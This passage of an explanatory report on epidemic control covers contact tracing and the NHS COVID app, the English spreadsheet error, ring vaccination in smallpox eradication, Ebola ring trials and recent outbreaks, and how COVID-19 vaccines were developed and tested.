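If 30 percent of people use the app, it covers 9 percent of contacts at best. To reach the 39 percent in the example above, 63 percent of people would have to use it, assuming perfect detection and obedience. If detection and obedience are each 80 percent, 78 percent of people would have to use it.

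The hopeful part of the paper relied on data from China, where cases had doubled every 5 days. The researchers acknowledged that the epidemic seemed to be growing faster in Western Europe. If so, they wrote, isolation and tracing would control it only with near-universal use of the app and near-perfect compliance. They recommended the app as one of several measures.

### The English spreadsheet error

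Tracing is hard to evaluate because governments rarely introduce it alone, and places that trace well tend to differ in other ways. A data error in England created a natural experiment. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, nearly 16,000 positive tests failed to reach NHS Test and Trace because a spreadsheet had run out of rows. The patients received their results as usual, but tracers did not learn of the cases until the authorities found the error on 3 October.

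The error affected some areas much more than others, apparently by chance. In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared later infections and deaths in areas with many missing cases and areas with few, controlling for the earlier course of the epidemic in each area. Infections and deaths rose more in the areas with more missing cases. Their most conservative estimates, from an earlier version of the paper, were more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. In the published version, they estimated that timely tracing of a case was associated with 63 percent fewer subsequent infections over six weeks than late tracing.

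Unlike the two economists, Findlater's team had the list of affected cases. They followed 15,285 of those patients and compared them with 43,742 others who had tested positive at community sites at about the same time. The error lengthened the typical time from test to completed tracing from 3 days to 6 and reduced the share of contacts reached from 58 to 51 percent. Yet the affected patients' contacts were no more likely overall to test positive. There was a clear difference among people outside the household who had met an infected contact. Of these, 7.9 percent caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9 percent in the other. The team found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, though deaths were too rare for a small effect to show.

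The two results are hard to reconcile. An excess of 125,000 infections amounts to about eight for each delayed case. In the individual records, the delayed patients' contacts and those contacts' own contacts together produced about 3,100 infections, many of which would have happened anyway. The rest of the excess would have to come from people whom no patient named, from later links in the chains of transmission, or from the backlog's strain on the tracing service. All three are somewhat plausible, since the epidemic was growing and an extra infection in September could have led to several more by November.

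Both studies have weaknesses. Fetzer and Graeber had to use changes in published totals to infer which cases were missing, and they cautioned that such effects are hard to estimate when infections grow exponentially and spread between areas. Findlater's team could count only infections among named contacts, and several team members worked for the UK Health Security Agency, the government body responsible for the data. The team also compared slow tracing with slower tracing. If patients took a test one day after falling ill, even the unaffected service usually reached contacts on day 4. The rough calculation above implies that reaching a contact that late prevents only 7 percent of onward infections, so a further three-day delay could make little difference.

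Findlater's team found more transmission outside the home, where one would expect it, so the error probably did cause additional infections, but the figure of 125,000 looks high. A small effect would not show that tracing is useless, because the English service may have been too slow for its delays to matter much.

### The NHS app

In September 2020, England and Wales introduced a Bluetooth app of the kind Ferretti's team had proposed. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, reports two estimates by Wymant and colleagues of the app's effect up to the end of December. A statistical analysis of how cases varied with uptake of the app suggested that it had prevented 594,000 cases (range 317,000 to 914,000) and 8,700 deaths. A model of the tracing process suggested that it had prevented 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000) and 4,200 deaths.

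The statistical figure is easier to doubt because people in areas where many installed the app may also have been more careful in other ways, or better able to work from home, and no adjustment can fully remove such differences. The modelled figure avoids that problem but depends on assumptions about what people did after an alert. Each additional percentage point of uptake reduced cases by 2.3 percent according to the statistical analysis and 0.8 percent according to the model. Even the lower estimate of total cases prevented, about half the higher one, suggests that the app was worth having, although it did not bring the epidemic under control.

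Evidence from elsewhere is even weaker. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* found seven real-world studies of tracing. In one, which covered 313 Chinese cities, stricter tracing was associated with fewer new cases, but cities that traced strictly may well have restricted people in other ways too. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* rates the observational evidence as consistent but of very low certainty. It rates the modelling evidence as much more certain, but only on the assumption that tracing is prompt and thorough and that quarantine works.

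### When cases outnumber tracers

Contact tracing takes more work as cases increase. Hellewell and colleagues simulated outbreaks, and in many of those that tracing eventually controlled, 25 to 100 people fell ill in the worst week. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, each patient named 6 to 20 contacts. At 20 contacts each, 100 patients in a week would mean finding 2,000 people and then calling or visiting them for days.

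Suppose a service can handle 1,000 new cases a week, and for those cases it quarantines 60 percent of infected contacts in time. If R is 1.65 before tracing, then at 1,000 cases a week tracing lowers it to 0.66 and the outbreak shrinks quickly. At 2,000 cases a week the service can handle only half of them, so the share of all infected contacts quarantined in time falls to 30 percent and R is 1.16. At 10,000 cases a week the share is 6 percent and R is 1.55, almost as high as without tracing. The tipping point is just above 1,500 cases a week, so the service would end an outbreak of 1,400 cases a week but lose control of one of 1,600.

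A real service probably deteriorates sooner, because unfinished cases form a queue and everyone in the queue waits longer. This happened in England when the cases missing because of the spreadsheet error arrived together. Of the contacts the service successfully traced, the share reached within 24 hours fell from above 80 percent to just above 60 percent and took about a month to recover. Fetzer and Graeber found that tracing also worsened more in areas with more missing cases.

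As with hospital beds, extra capacity gains little time when cases double every 3 days. If a tracing service's tipping point is 1,500 cases a week, an unnoticed outbreak of 100 cases a week would reach it in about 12 days. The outbreak would reach the tipping point of a service ten times as large only 10 days later. Detecting the outbreak 10 days earlier would therefore gain as much time as having ten times the staff.

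Apps avoid part of this problem because alerts take no staff time, but a service can still run short of tests, and people may tire of repeated alerts. If cases have passed the tipping point, a government can also restrict everyone's contacts until cases fall below it again. Tracing may then be able to keep cases down, and tracers will have fewer people to find because each patient will have met fewer people.

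## Ring vaccination and the eradication of smallpox

Ring vaccination means vaccinating the contacts of each case, and often the contacts' contacts, instead of the whole population. The smallpox vaccine often prevented illness even when people received it shortly after exposure, so it could protect infected contacts themselves, whereas quarantine only stops them from passing on the disease. Ring vaccination became central to smallpox eradication after mass vaccination had eliminated the disease from many countries but not from the worst affected ones.

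### The plan to vaccinate everyone

WHO's member countries resolved in 1959 to eradicate smallpox. According to Rosenberg, Ahmad and Weintraub's *Eradicating Smallpox* (2022), they set out to vaccinate 80 percent of people in each country, which planners took to be the herd-immunity threshold. In 1967, when WHO began a better-funded programme with a ten-year deadline, smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million.

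In western and central Africa, the US government supported a campaign to vaccinate everyone against smallpox and young children against measles. Mobile teams called villagers to collection points and used jet injectors, which force vaccine through the skin without a needle. One injector could vaccinate up to 1,000 people an hour.

High coverage did not always prevent outbreaks. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes a survey in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki which showed that a mass campaign had successfully vaccinated 88 percent of residents. Soon afterwards, 33 people there caught smallpox. In a 2006 interview, Global Health Chronicles' *Dr. William Foege*, William Foege, an American doctor who worked on the campaign, remembered the coverage as about 93 percent and said that everyone who caught the disease belonged to a church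 whose members had refused vaccination. In Central Java, a 1969 survey put coverage above 95 percent, yet the province recorded more than 1,700 cases that year. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that nearly all were among people the vaccinators had missed.

The herd-immunity threshold is misleading when unvaccinated people mix mainly with each other. If R0 is 5, the threshold is 80 percent. Suppose 90 percent of a city is immune. If everyone mixes evenly, each infected person infects 0.5 others on average. But if the unvaccinated 10 percent all belong to one congregation, and 60 percent of their contacts are with fellow members, each infected member infects three others on average.

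A WHO expert committee had raised the vaccination target to 100 percent in 1964 because it expected smallpox to reach even isolated pockets of unvaccinated people. Teams trying to meet high targets often vaccinated the same schoolchildren repeatedly, because schools were easy to reach. They also had little idea where the disease was. Nigeria's health services, for example, reported only about 5 percent of cases.

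### A vaccine shortage in eastern Nigeria

On 4 December 1966, before most of the campaign's supplies had reached eastern Nigeria, a missionary radioed Foege about a possible outbreak. Foege's team rode to the village on mopeds and confirmed smallpox. Missionaries in the area spoke to each other by radio every evening, so that night Foege assigned each of them a section of the map and asked them to send runners to every village in it. A day later he knew which villages had cases.

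The team used most of its vaccine in the infected villages. It then used local markets and family ties to predict where people from those villages were likely to travel, and gave the remaining vaccine in three of those areas. Smallpox was already incubating in two of them, but the team had vaccinated there before anyone fell ill. The outbreak ended within three or four weeks.

Accounts differ on what share of the population the team vaccinated. The Lasker Foundation's *William Foege* puts it at 7 to 8 percent and says that containment took two weeks. In the interview, Foege said only that the proportion was very small. *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes an outbreak of 19 cases that ended in four weeks and two others, of 14 and 5 cases, that ended within three. It gives no percentage for these outbreaks, but reports that teams vaccinated 750,000 of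 the 12 million people in eastern Nigeria, about 6 percent, from the last weeks of 1966 through June 1967. The Lasker figure may be a version of that regional one.

Transmission in the region appeared to have ended by late June 1967, shortly before civil war stopped the work. This result cannot be credited to rings alone, because the 750,000 people vaccinated included those reached by mass campaigns. Teams vaccinated 46,500 people in and around Abakaliki in a single week, and they finished with a mass campaign in Enugu, the last infected area. Eastern Nigeria was also easier to clear of smallpox than it had seemed. The disease usually entered from the north and did not persist in most of the region, and the area of the first outbreaks had recorded no epidemic since 1950.

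Foege was not the first to vaccinate this way. Shortly after the Second World War, the physician C. W. Dixon ended an outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, with very little vaccine. His workers first vaccinated people in the tents where someone was ill and moved on to neighbouring tents only if they had vaccine left. Lane credits Dixon with the term "ring vaccination".

### Surveillance and containment

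The smallpox campaign called its method surveillance and containment because vaccination was only part of it. Teams first searched for cases. In West Africa, they stopped waiting for reports from clinics and took pictures of smallpox patients to markets and schools, where they asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. Village chiefs, teachers, missionaries and leprosy workers also reported suspected cases. An investigator then visited to confirm the diagnosis and find out how far the disease had spread.

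Next, workers isolated the patient, preferably at home. Hospitals had no effective treatment, and many put smallpox patients in wards with other people. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the WHO history, reports that staff sometimes called these hospitals "smallpox transmission hospitals". Families hid patients to keep them out of these hospitals. They were more willing to cooperate when a relative could nurse the patient. The team vaccinated that relative.

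Workers then listed the patient's contacts and vaccinated them, often returning at night to find people who had been at a market or in distant fields. They watched the contacts for fever so they could isolate anyone who fell ill before that person became infectious. Finally, they vaccinated a second ring, often the rest of the village, in case a vaccination had failed or an infected contact was missing from the list.

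### The race between vaccine and virus

Smallpox usually incubates for 10 to 14 days, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. The rash appears two to four days after the fever begins. Patients transmit little or no virus until sores appear in the mouth and throat, at about the same time as the rash. The vaccine contains a related, milder virus, which provokes immunity faster than smallpox causes illness. According to Lane, vaccination can prevent the disease until about three days after contact.

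| Days after exposure | Contact without vaccine | Contact vaccinated on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Smallpox virus multiplies; no symptoms | Vaccine virus starts to multiply in the skin |
| 8–12 | Usually still well | Immunity develops |
| 10–14 | Fever begins | Often no illness, or a milder one |
| 12–18 | Rash appears and transmission begins | Little or no transmission |

Teams rarely arrived early enough to protect everyone the first patient had infected, but they could still keep those people from spreading the disease. Suppose a man develops a rash on day 0 and infects his brother on day 2. The brother has a fever on day 14 and becomes infectious on about day 17. A team that arrives by day 5 can probably protect the brother. A team that arrives on day 14 is too late to protect him, but it has about three days to isolate him and vaccinate everyone he might infect before he becomes infectious.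 It cannot prevent the other infections the first man caused before it arrived.

Smallpox therefore gave health workers about two weeks to prevent the next round of infections, whereas COVID-19 tracers had two or three days. The long incubation period also slowed growth. With a generation interval of 16 days and an R of 3, cases double about every 10 days.

### Results in West Africa

In July 1968 most of the infected countries in western and central Africa agreed to prioritize finding and containing outbreaks. Nigeria, still at war, chose to finish its mass vaccination first, although American epidemiologists contained outbreaks there too.

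The new effort started in September, when smallpox was at its seasonal low. The National Communicable Disease Center's *The SEP Report* (1969) explains the timing with case counts from 1960 to 1967. For each case reported in September, there were on average 27 cases in the following eleven months, compared with 5 for each case reported in April. Ending a chain of transmission in September might therefore prevent about five times as many infections as ending one in April.

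More searching at first raised the number of known cases in nine countries, from 197 in August 1968 to 289 in September. The number then fell to 140 in December. Teams found 5 percent of known cases through active search in the first half of the year and 65 percent in the last three months. The usual rise in cases did not occur in early 1969. The average size of a known outbreak fell from 19 cases in the first half of 1968 to 5 in January 1969, although, according to the report, teams may have begun to define outbreaks differently. The region had its last case in May 1970, more than a year and a half ahead of schedule.

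### The redesign in India and Bangladesh

By September 1973 smallpox was still spreading continuously in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. Simple containment had worked in most other places even when teams did it carelessly. They often missed people who were away during the day, and an outbreak might continue for several generations of transmission before it ended.

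This was not enough in northern India, where the population was dense and health staff often suppressed reports of cases. Infected people also travelled far. Investigators traced the sources of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974–1975 and found that 18 percent had come from outside the state, compared with about 2 percent from outside the province in Ethiopia.

WHO and Indian officials first changed the search for cases, assigning more than 120,000 health workers to visit villages across the country. Each state took 7 to 10 days to search. The first search, in 1973, found more than 10,000 cases, far more than the containment staff could handle. Supervisors reported that workers had visited 90 percent of villages, but independent teams found that they had visited fewer than half. Officials then checked a sample of villages after every search and repeated the search wherever coverage was below 85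 percent. They also stopped asking the people who found cases to contain them, because the extra work discouraged reporting.

At the beginning of 1974, most Indian states offered 50 rupees to anyone who reported a case, when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. The states doubled the reward at the end of the year. Health workers did not publicize it at first because they hoped to claim it themselves, so officials added a second reward for the worker who investigated the case. House-to-house searches, which began in autumn 1974, found 62 percent of the outbreaks India discovered in 1974–1975, while reports from the public led to only 8 percent.

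Until the summer of 1974, teams isolated the patient and vaccinated household contacts and people in about 30 surrounding households, but some outbreaks they thought they had contained kept spreading. Under the system that replaced this, a team leader mapped the village and had workers number every door and list all the residents before vaccination began, because people found it harder to hide once their names were on a list. Vaccinators stayed overnight, and eventually one of them remained for 42 days after the last case. Other teams searched and vaccinated in the surrounding 8 to 10 kilometres, which could mean visiting 10,000 people or more.

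Workers nailed shut all but one door of the patient's house. Four paid guards took turns at the remaining door, keeping the patient inside, vaccinating every visitor and taking in food, water and firewood. If a supervisor found the house unguarded, all four lost their jobs and their pay.

Managers measured how fast each step happened and investigated when it took too long.

| What managers measured | Standard | Results |
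|---|---|---|
| Time from first case to discovery | 75% of outbreaks found within 14 days | India 57% in 1974–1975; Bangladesh just over 70% in 1975 |
| Time from discovery to containment | Start on the same day | India met this in about 60% of outbreaks |
| New cases after containment began, India | None after 20 days | Missed in 25–30% of outbreaks in 1974 and 5% in 1975 |
| New cases after containment began, Bangladesh | None after 15 days | Missed in 25% from November 1974 and under 10% by June 1975 |

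India never met the standard for discovering outbreaks, yet it eradicated smallpox, probably because teams that arrived late could still prevent the next generation of cases. Progress also accelerated as outbreaks became fewer, since each team had more time for those that remained. A contact-tracing service with too many cases has less time for each one as cases increase. India and Bangladesh had their last cases in 1975. The last person to catch endemic smallpox was an unvaccinated hospital worker in Somalia in 1977.

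### Why smallpox was a favourable target

The results of the same campaign in West Africa depended heavily on the disease. Its teams also vaccinated children against measles, giving more than 28 million doses by the end of 1972. In cities, measles cases fell by about half for only a year after each campaign. One person with measles often infected six or more others, and investigators had trouble tracing the chains of transmission. Half of the cases in urban and populous rural areas were in children under 15 months, many of whom had been too young for the vaccine to work when a team last visited.

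Smallpox spread relatively slowly, and cases were relatively easy to find. Most people who caught it had spent a long time face to face with someone visibly ill, and even a child could recognize the rash from a picture. Patients were usually too sick to travel once they became infectious. The epidemiologist Thomas Mack, who studied the 47 times travellers brought smallpox into Europe between 1950 and 1971, called the disease "a plodding nuisance with more bark than bite". In 13 of those instances, nobody else caught it.

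The milder form of smallpox in Ethiopia and Somalia was harder to contain. Many patients felt well enough to work and walk about, so they saw little reason to accept isolation. Compliance improved when workers gave recovering patients new clothes.

Smallpox had no animal host. Yellow fever infects monkeys as well as people, and *House on Fire* (Foege, 2011) recounts how this defeated an earlier attempt to eradicate it. The smallpox vaccine was cheap, protected people for at least ten years and, once freeze-dried, did not need constant refrigeration. The virus did not evolve to evade the vaccine. From the late 1960s, workers could give the vaccine with a two-pronged needle that cost half a cent and used about a fifth as much vaccine as other methods. New vaccinators could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

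### How much the rings achieved

Foege and Lane both attribute the rapid disappearance of smallpox from West Africa to the change of strategy. They know the campaign well, but they also helped to lead it. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) object in *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* that histories sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which directed the West African campaign, overemphasize innovations there. They argue that historians have neglected earlier vaccination and surveillance in Asia and Latin America.

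Mass vaccination had made containment easier. By the time the West African teams intensified containment, they had vaccinated nearly half of the region's population, and the CDC expected immunity to be higher than ever. Reported cases in the first five months of 1968 were already 43 percent lower than a year earlier. Mass vaccination then sped up. In the countries that had adopted the new strategy, excluding Sierra Leone, teams gave 34 percent more smallpox vaccinations in the last quarter of 1968 than in the same quarter of 1967.

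A simple model shows how the two methods help each other. If a fraction p of people are already immune, and containment prevents a fraction v of the infections that would still occur, then

R = R0 × (1 − p) × (1 − v).

With an R0 of 5 and no immunity, containment must prevent more than 80 percent of infections. That threshold falls to 60 percent if half the population is immune, and to a third if 70 percent is immune. Tracers also have fewer infected people to find when there is prior immunity. The model assumes that immune people are evenly spread, but containment was most valuable where they were not.

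Neither mass vaccination nor containment was always necessary. Côte d'Ivoire interrupted transmission in 1966 with mobile mass-vaccination teams. Sierra Leone had little immunity and the highest reported rate of smallpox in the world in 1967, yet seven of its 13 districts were free of the disease before mass vaccination was due to begin. Three neighbouring districts of West Java each tried a different strategy: containment alone, containment with mass vaccination, and mass vaccination followed by containment. The results persuaded Indonesian officials that containment was better, although the comparison was not randomized.

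Ring vaccination could end smallpox outbreaks where immunity was low, and it reached clusters that mass campaigns kept missing. Over most of the infected world, though, it worked in populations that earlier vaccination had partly protected, so the evidence does not show that it eradicated smallpox alone.

This mattered again in 2002, when governments were planning for a terrorist attack with smallpox. Most young people had never been vaccinated. Edward Kaplan and colleagues modelled an attack that infected 1,000 people in a city of 10 million and concluded that immediate mass vaccination would prevent far more deaths than tracing and vaccinating contacts. Their model limited how many people the health service could handle each day, so a large outbreak could overwhelm the tracers. It also assumed that patients infected others before they had symptoms and that tracers found only half of their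 contacts. Lane objects that this contradicts experience with smallpox.

Elizabeth Halloran and colleagues, who simulated smaller communities the same year, were more favourable to ring vaccination. They did not explicitly model limits on staff, and in some scenarios they assumed that older adults kept some immunity from childhood vaccination. Where nobody had prior immunity, they found that prompt mass vaccination controlled epidemics better, while vaccinating contacts prevented more cases per dose. Lane therefore overstates their result by listing their work among models in which containment beats mass vaccination in virtually all scenarios.

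The two models are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Ring vaccination is efficient when an outbreak is small enough to trace, but mass vaccination is safer once tracing can't keep up. Authorities can also combine them. In the simulations in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, adding ring vaccination to a limited mass-vaccination campaign made containment considerably more likely.

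### The Ebola trial in Guinea

In 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO, Guinea's government and other partners began a randomized trial of the single-dose vaccine now called Ervebo. Ebola was becoming rare by then, and a trial in the general population might have had too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked. The investigators therefore recruited rings of people around each new patient, because these people were at much higher risk.

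Each cluster consisted of a patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, about 90 people on average. The investigators randomly assigned 51 clusters to immediate vaccination and 47 to vaccination 21 days later. They counted cases from the tenth day onwards, because people who fell ill earlier had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. From then on, no one vaccinated in the immediate-vaccination clusters fell ill, while 16 people in seven of the delayed clusters did.

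The investigators estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 69 to 100 percent. If the vaccine had no effect, there would have been about a 0.5 percent chance that all seven affected clusters would be in the delayed group. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine on the basis of the trial, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

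Critics pointed out that this comparison was uneven because it compared people who had accepted immediate vaccination with everyone eligible in the delayed clusters, including people who later refused. When the investigators compared everyone eligible in both groups, vaccinated or not, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Including unvaccinated people should make the measured effect smaller, since the vaccine cannot directly protect them. The trial also had no placebo, so participants knew whether they had received the vaccine. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2017 that the vaccine probably gave some protection but that the trial left uncertain how much.

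The trial tested a vaccine given in rings but did not compare ring vaccination with other ways of using the vaccine. The Ebola vaccine also has less time to work than the smallpox vaccine had. Ebola patients often fall ill 8 to 10 days after infection, which is about as long as the vaccine takes to work. Ring vaccination may therefore come too late for many of a patient's contacts and do more to protect the contacts of those contacts.

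### Ebola outbreaks in 2025 and 2026

Health workers have used Ervebo, a vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola virus, in several outbreaks of that species in the past decade, according to Gavi (2026), an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. During a 2025 outbreak of the same species in Kasai, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they vaccinated more than 40,000 people. The outbreak ended in December after 64 cases. Health workers were also isolating patients and tracing contacts, so the vaccine's contribution is unknown.

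No licensed vaccine exists for the other species. Uganda declared an outbreak of the Sudan species in January 2025, and researchers started a ring trial of an experimental vaccine four days later. MyJoyOnline reported that they could start so quickly because health officials had prepared for a trial during an outbreak in 2022. The first ring had about 40 people, according to NE Herald's *Uganda*. The outbreak ended after 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

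In 2026 the Bundibugyo species caused the largest Ebola outbreak recorded in the DRC. When WHO declared an international emergency in mid-May, no vaccine for this species was ready for human trials. Newstrends reported expert estimates that one candidate, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, could be ready for efficacy trials in two to three months. The experts considered a single-dose candidate more promising but expected it to take seven to nine months.

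By 1 August the outbreak had reached 3,748 cases and 1,657 deaths, according to *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (UN News, 2026). By early September there were 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths, according to *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak surpasses 5,700 cases without a validated vaccine* (Shroff, 2026). Cases rose by more than 400 a week. If each case had needed a separate ring of 90 people, as in Guinea, health workers would have had to find nearly 40,000 people every week. Many rings would have overlapped, but even half that number would have been very hard to trace.

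WHO's advisers recommended in August that researchers test Ervebo against Bundibugyo in a ring trial. They warned that it might not do much to prevent illness or transmission, although it might prevent deaths, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Urges Ervebo Vaccine Trial in DR Congo Ebola Outbreak*. A vaccine that saves the lives of infected contacts is worth giving, but vaccinating a ring of contacts will not contain the outbreak if they can still infect others.

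ABC News' *Congo begins vaccinations to fight the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history* (2026) reported that vaccination with Ervebo began in late August. In November the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called for wider access to the vaccine, citing growing evidence that it might help people exposed to Bundibugyo. That month WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) announced that expert groups had recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to the trial in the DRC. By 1 December, more than six months after the emergency declaration, vaccine trials against the outbreak's own strain had begun, according to Euronews' *Ebola vaccine trial begins to fight DR Congo's worst outbreak* (2026).

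Testing delayed the Oxford vaccine more than manufacturing did. The Serum Institute made doses in two weeks because it already produced other vaccines with the same technology, and it stockpiled 620,000 before anyone knew whether they worked, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*. But researchers still needed more animal data, and the first of 50 healthy volunteers in Britain did not receive the vaccine until 24 July.

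## Vaccine development during COVID-19

Ring vaccination requires an effective vaccine, and none existed for COVID-19 in January 2020. Developers produced several within a year, compared with about four years for the mumps vaccine, which is often cited as the previous record.

The timeline covers the vaccine from the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the one from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech.

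| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Researchers publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH settle on their design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes its first batch for human trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Both vaccines enter large efficacy trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first efficacy result | 303 |
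| 2 December | Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December | Britain begins vaccinating the public | 332 |
| 11 and 18 December | The United States authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech, then Moderna | 335 and 342 |
| Early November 2021 | Half of the world's people have had at least one dose | About 660 |

China and Russia had started giving their own vaccines to some people earlier in 2020, before large trials had finished.

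Designing Moderna's vaccine took 2 of the 326 days between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's first authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine. Making and checking the first batch took about two months, and the Pfizer-BioNTech efficacy trial took 105 days to give a result. Manufacture and delivery took the longest, with another 11 months needed to reach half the world's population.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

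Cells make proteins by reading messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived copy of genetic instructions. An mRNA vaccine supplies the instructions for one protein from a virus. Developers of the COVID-19 vaccines chose the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Some of the recipient's cells take up the mRNA and make spikes, which cannot cause an infection on their own. The immune system learns to recognize the spikes and can then react faster to the virus. The cells break down the mRNA within days.

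RNA breaks down easily, and the body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection. Vaccine developers wrapped the mRNA in tiny fat particles, which protect it from enzymes and help it enter cells. They also replaced one of RNA's four building blocks with a modified version. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* explains that this change weakens the immune reaction to the RNA itself and increases the amount of protein that cells make from it.

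To make a traditional whole-virus vaccine, a manufacturer must grow large quantities of the virus and then kill or weaken it, and each virus needs its own growing conditions. An mRNA manufacturer uses enzymes to copy RNA from a DNA template and then adds a fat coating. Most of this process stays the same for a different virus, although the template changes. Moderna could therefore start production as soon as it had the virus's genetic sequence.

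### Why the design took only two days

Most of the design work for mRNA vaccines was done before the pandemic. According to *COVID-19*, a review of variants, vaccines and drugs, researchers first reported successful vaccination with mRNA in 1993, using mRNA that encoded an influenza protein. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* notes that regulators had not licensed any mRNA drug or vaccine for people when the pandemic began, but companies had tested several in early trials.

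Scientists had also studied the spikes of related coronaviruses, including those that cause SARS and MERS. A spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and many of the antibodies that best prevent infection recognize the earlier shape. A spike made in the laboratory tends to flip into the later shape. Researchers working on MERS had learned to hold it in the earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, a stiffer amino acid. In January 2020 they found the matching positions in the new virus's spike and made the same two changes. NIH and Moderna had already been working together on a MERS vaccine, so they also had a production method.

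Knowing the genome of a less familiar virus may not be enough to develop a vaccine against it. Researchers published the genome of HIV in 1985, and four decades later there was still no licensed vaccine.

Even for COVID-19, when a first design came quickly, finding the best version still took trials. BioNTech made four mRNA candidates and compared them in early trials. It chose the final one in late July, just before the large trial began, because that candidate produced good antibodies with fewer and milder side effects.

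### Overlapping stages and advance purchases

Vaccine trials normally run in sequence. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 involves hundreds, and phase 3 involves thousands or tens of thousands and tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies often pause between phases to analyse data and raise money, and they avoid paying for large-scale production until they know the vaccine works.

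In 2020 developers overlapped these steps. Moderna started phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July while it was still following its first volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases 2 and 3 in one trial. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and factories made doses before the vaccines were authorized, at the risk of having to discard them.

If early production costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, the expected loss is $500 million. Few companies would accept that, because they would receive only a small part of the benefit of finishing sooner. But the risk is worth taking for a government whose economy is losing far more than $500 million each month.

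The US government took on much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed. According to *Targeting COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Minority Populations in the US*, the programme directly funded Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Oxford and AstraZeneca, and two other partnerships. Pfizer took part only as a supplier, but it had a $1.95 billion US order for 100 million doses, payable once the vaccine was authorized and delivered. Its partner, BioNTech, received up to €375 million from the German government. Backing several candidates was sensible because some were likely to fail. Merck, which also had US funding, abandoned its vaccines in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses.

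Funding removed the gaps between stages but did much less to shorten the stages themselves. Pfizer cut its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials were short. At first, its vaccine also had to be kept at about −70°C, which made delivery harder in places without special freezers.

### What the trials found

In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, investigators randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to two injections of vaccine or placebo, 21 days apart. They counted people who developed symptoms and tested positive at least 7 days after the second injection. Moderna's trial had the same basic design, but the injections were 28 days apart and counting began 14 days after the second. The case counts below are for people with no sign of an earlier infection.

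| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants randomized | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 95% interval | 90.3–97.6% | 89.3–96.8% |

Efficacy is the proportion by which vaccination reduces the risk of illness:

efficacy = 1 − (risk in the vaccine group / risk in the placebo group).

In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 8 of 17,411 vaccinated people (0.046 percent) developed COVID-19, compared with 162 of 17,511 (0.925 percent) in the placebo group. The vaccinated group's risk was 5 percent of the placebo group's, so efficacy was 95 percent. Moderna's trial had 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, efficacy can be closely estimated from the case counts alone as 1 − 11/185, or 94.1 percent.

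An efficacy of 95 percent means that the rate of illness was 95 percent lower in the vaccine group than in the placebo group, not that 5 percent of vaccinated people fell ill. Fewer than one in 2,000 vaccinated people did, over an average of about six and a half weeks. The 95 percent figure applies only after both doses. Between the first and second doses, the vaccine group had 39 cases and the placebo group had 82, an efficacy of 52 percent, though many of the 39 fell ill before the first dose had time to work.

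### Why a trial has to wait for infections

Investigators cannot tell whether a vaccine prevents illness until enough people in the placebo group have fallen ill. Suppose each group has N people, the vaccine's efficacy is E, and unvaccinated people fall ill at a rate of r per year. The time needed to collect C cases is

t = C / [N × r × (2 − E)].

The Pfizer-BioNTech plan called for a final analysis at 164 cases. With about 17,500 people in each group, an efficacy of 95 percent and the observed placebo-group case rate of 7.3 percent a year, reaching 164 cases takes about 45 days. If the virus had been a tenth as common, it would have taken about 15 months. Investigators could have made up for this by recruiting ten times as many people, but recruitment takes months.

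Controlling an outbreak therefore delays the trial of a vaccine against it. A trial in a country such as New Zealand, which had almost no transmission for much of 2020, could not have produced this result. Of the trial's 152 sites, 130 were in the United States, where the virus was spreading widely.

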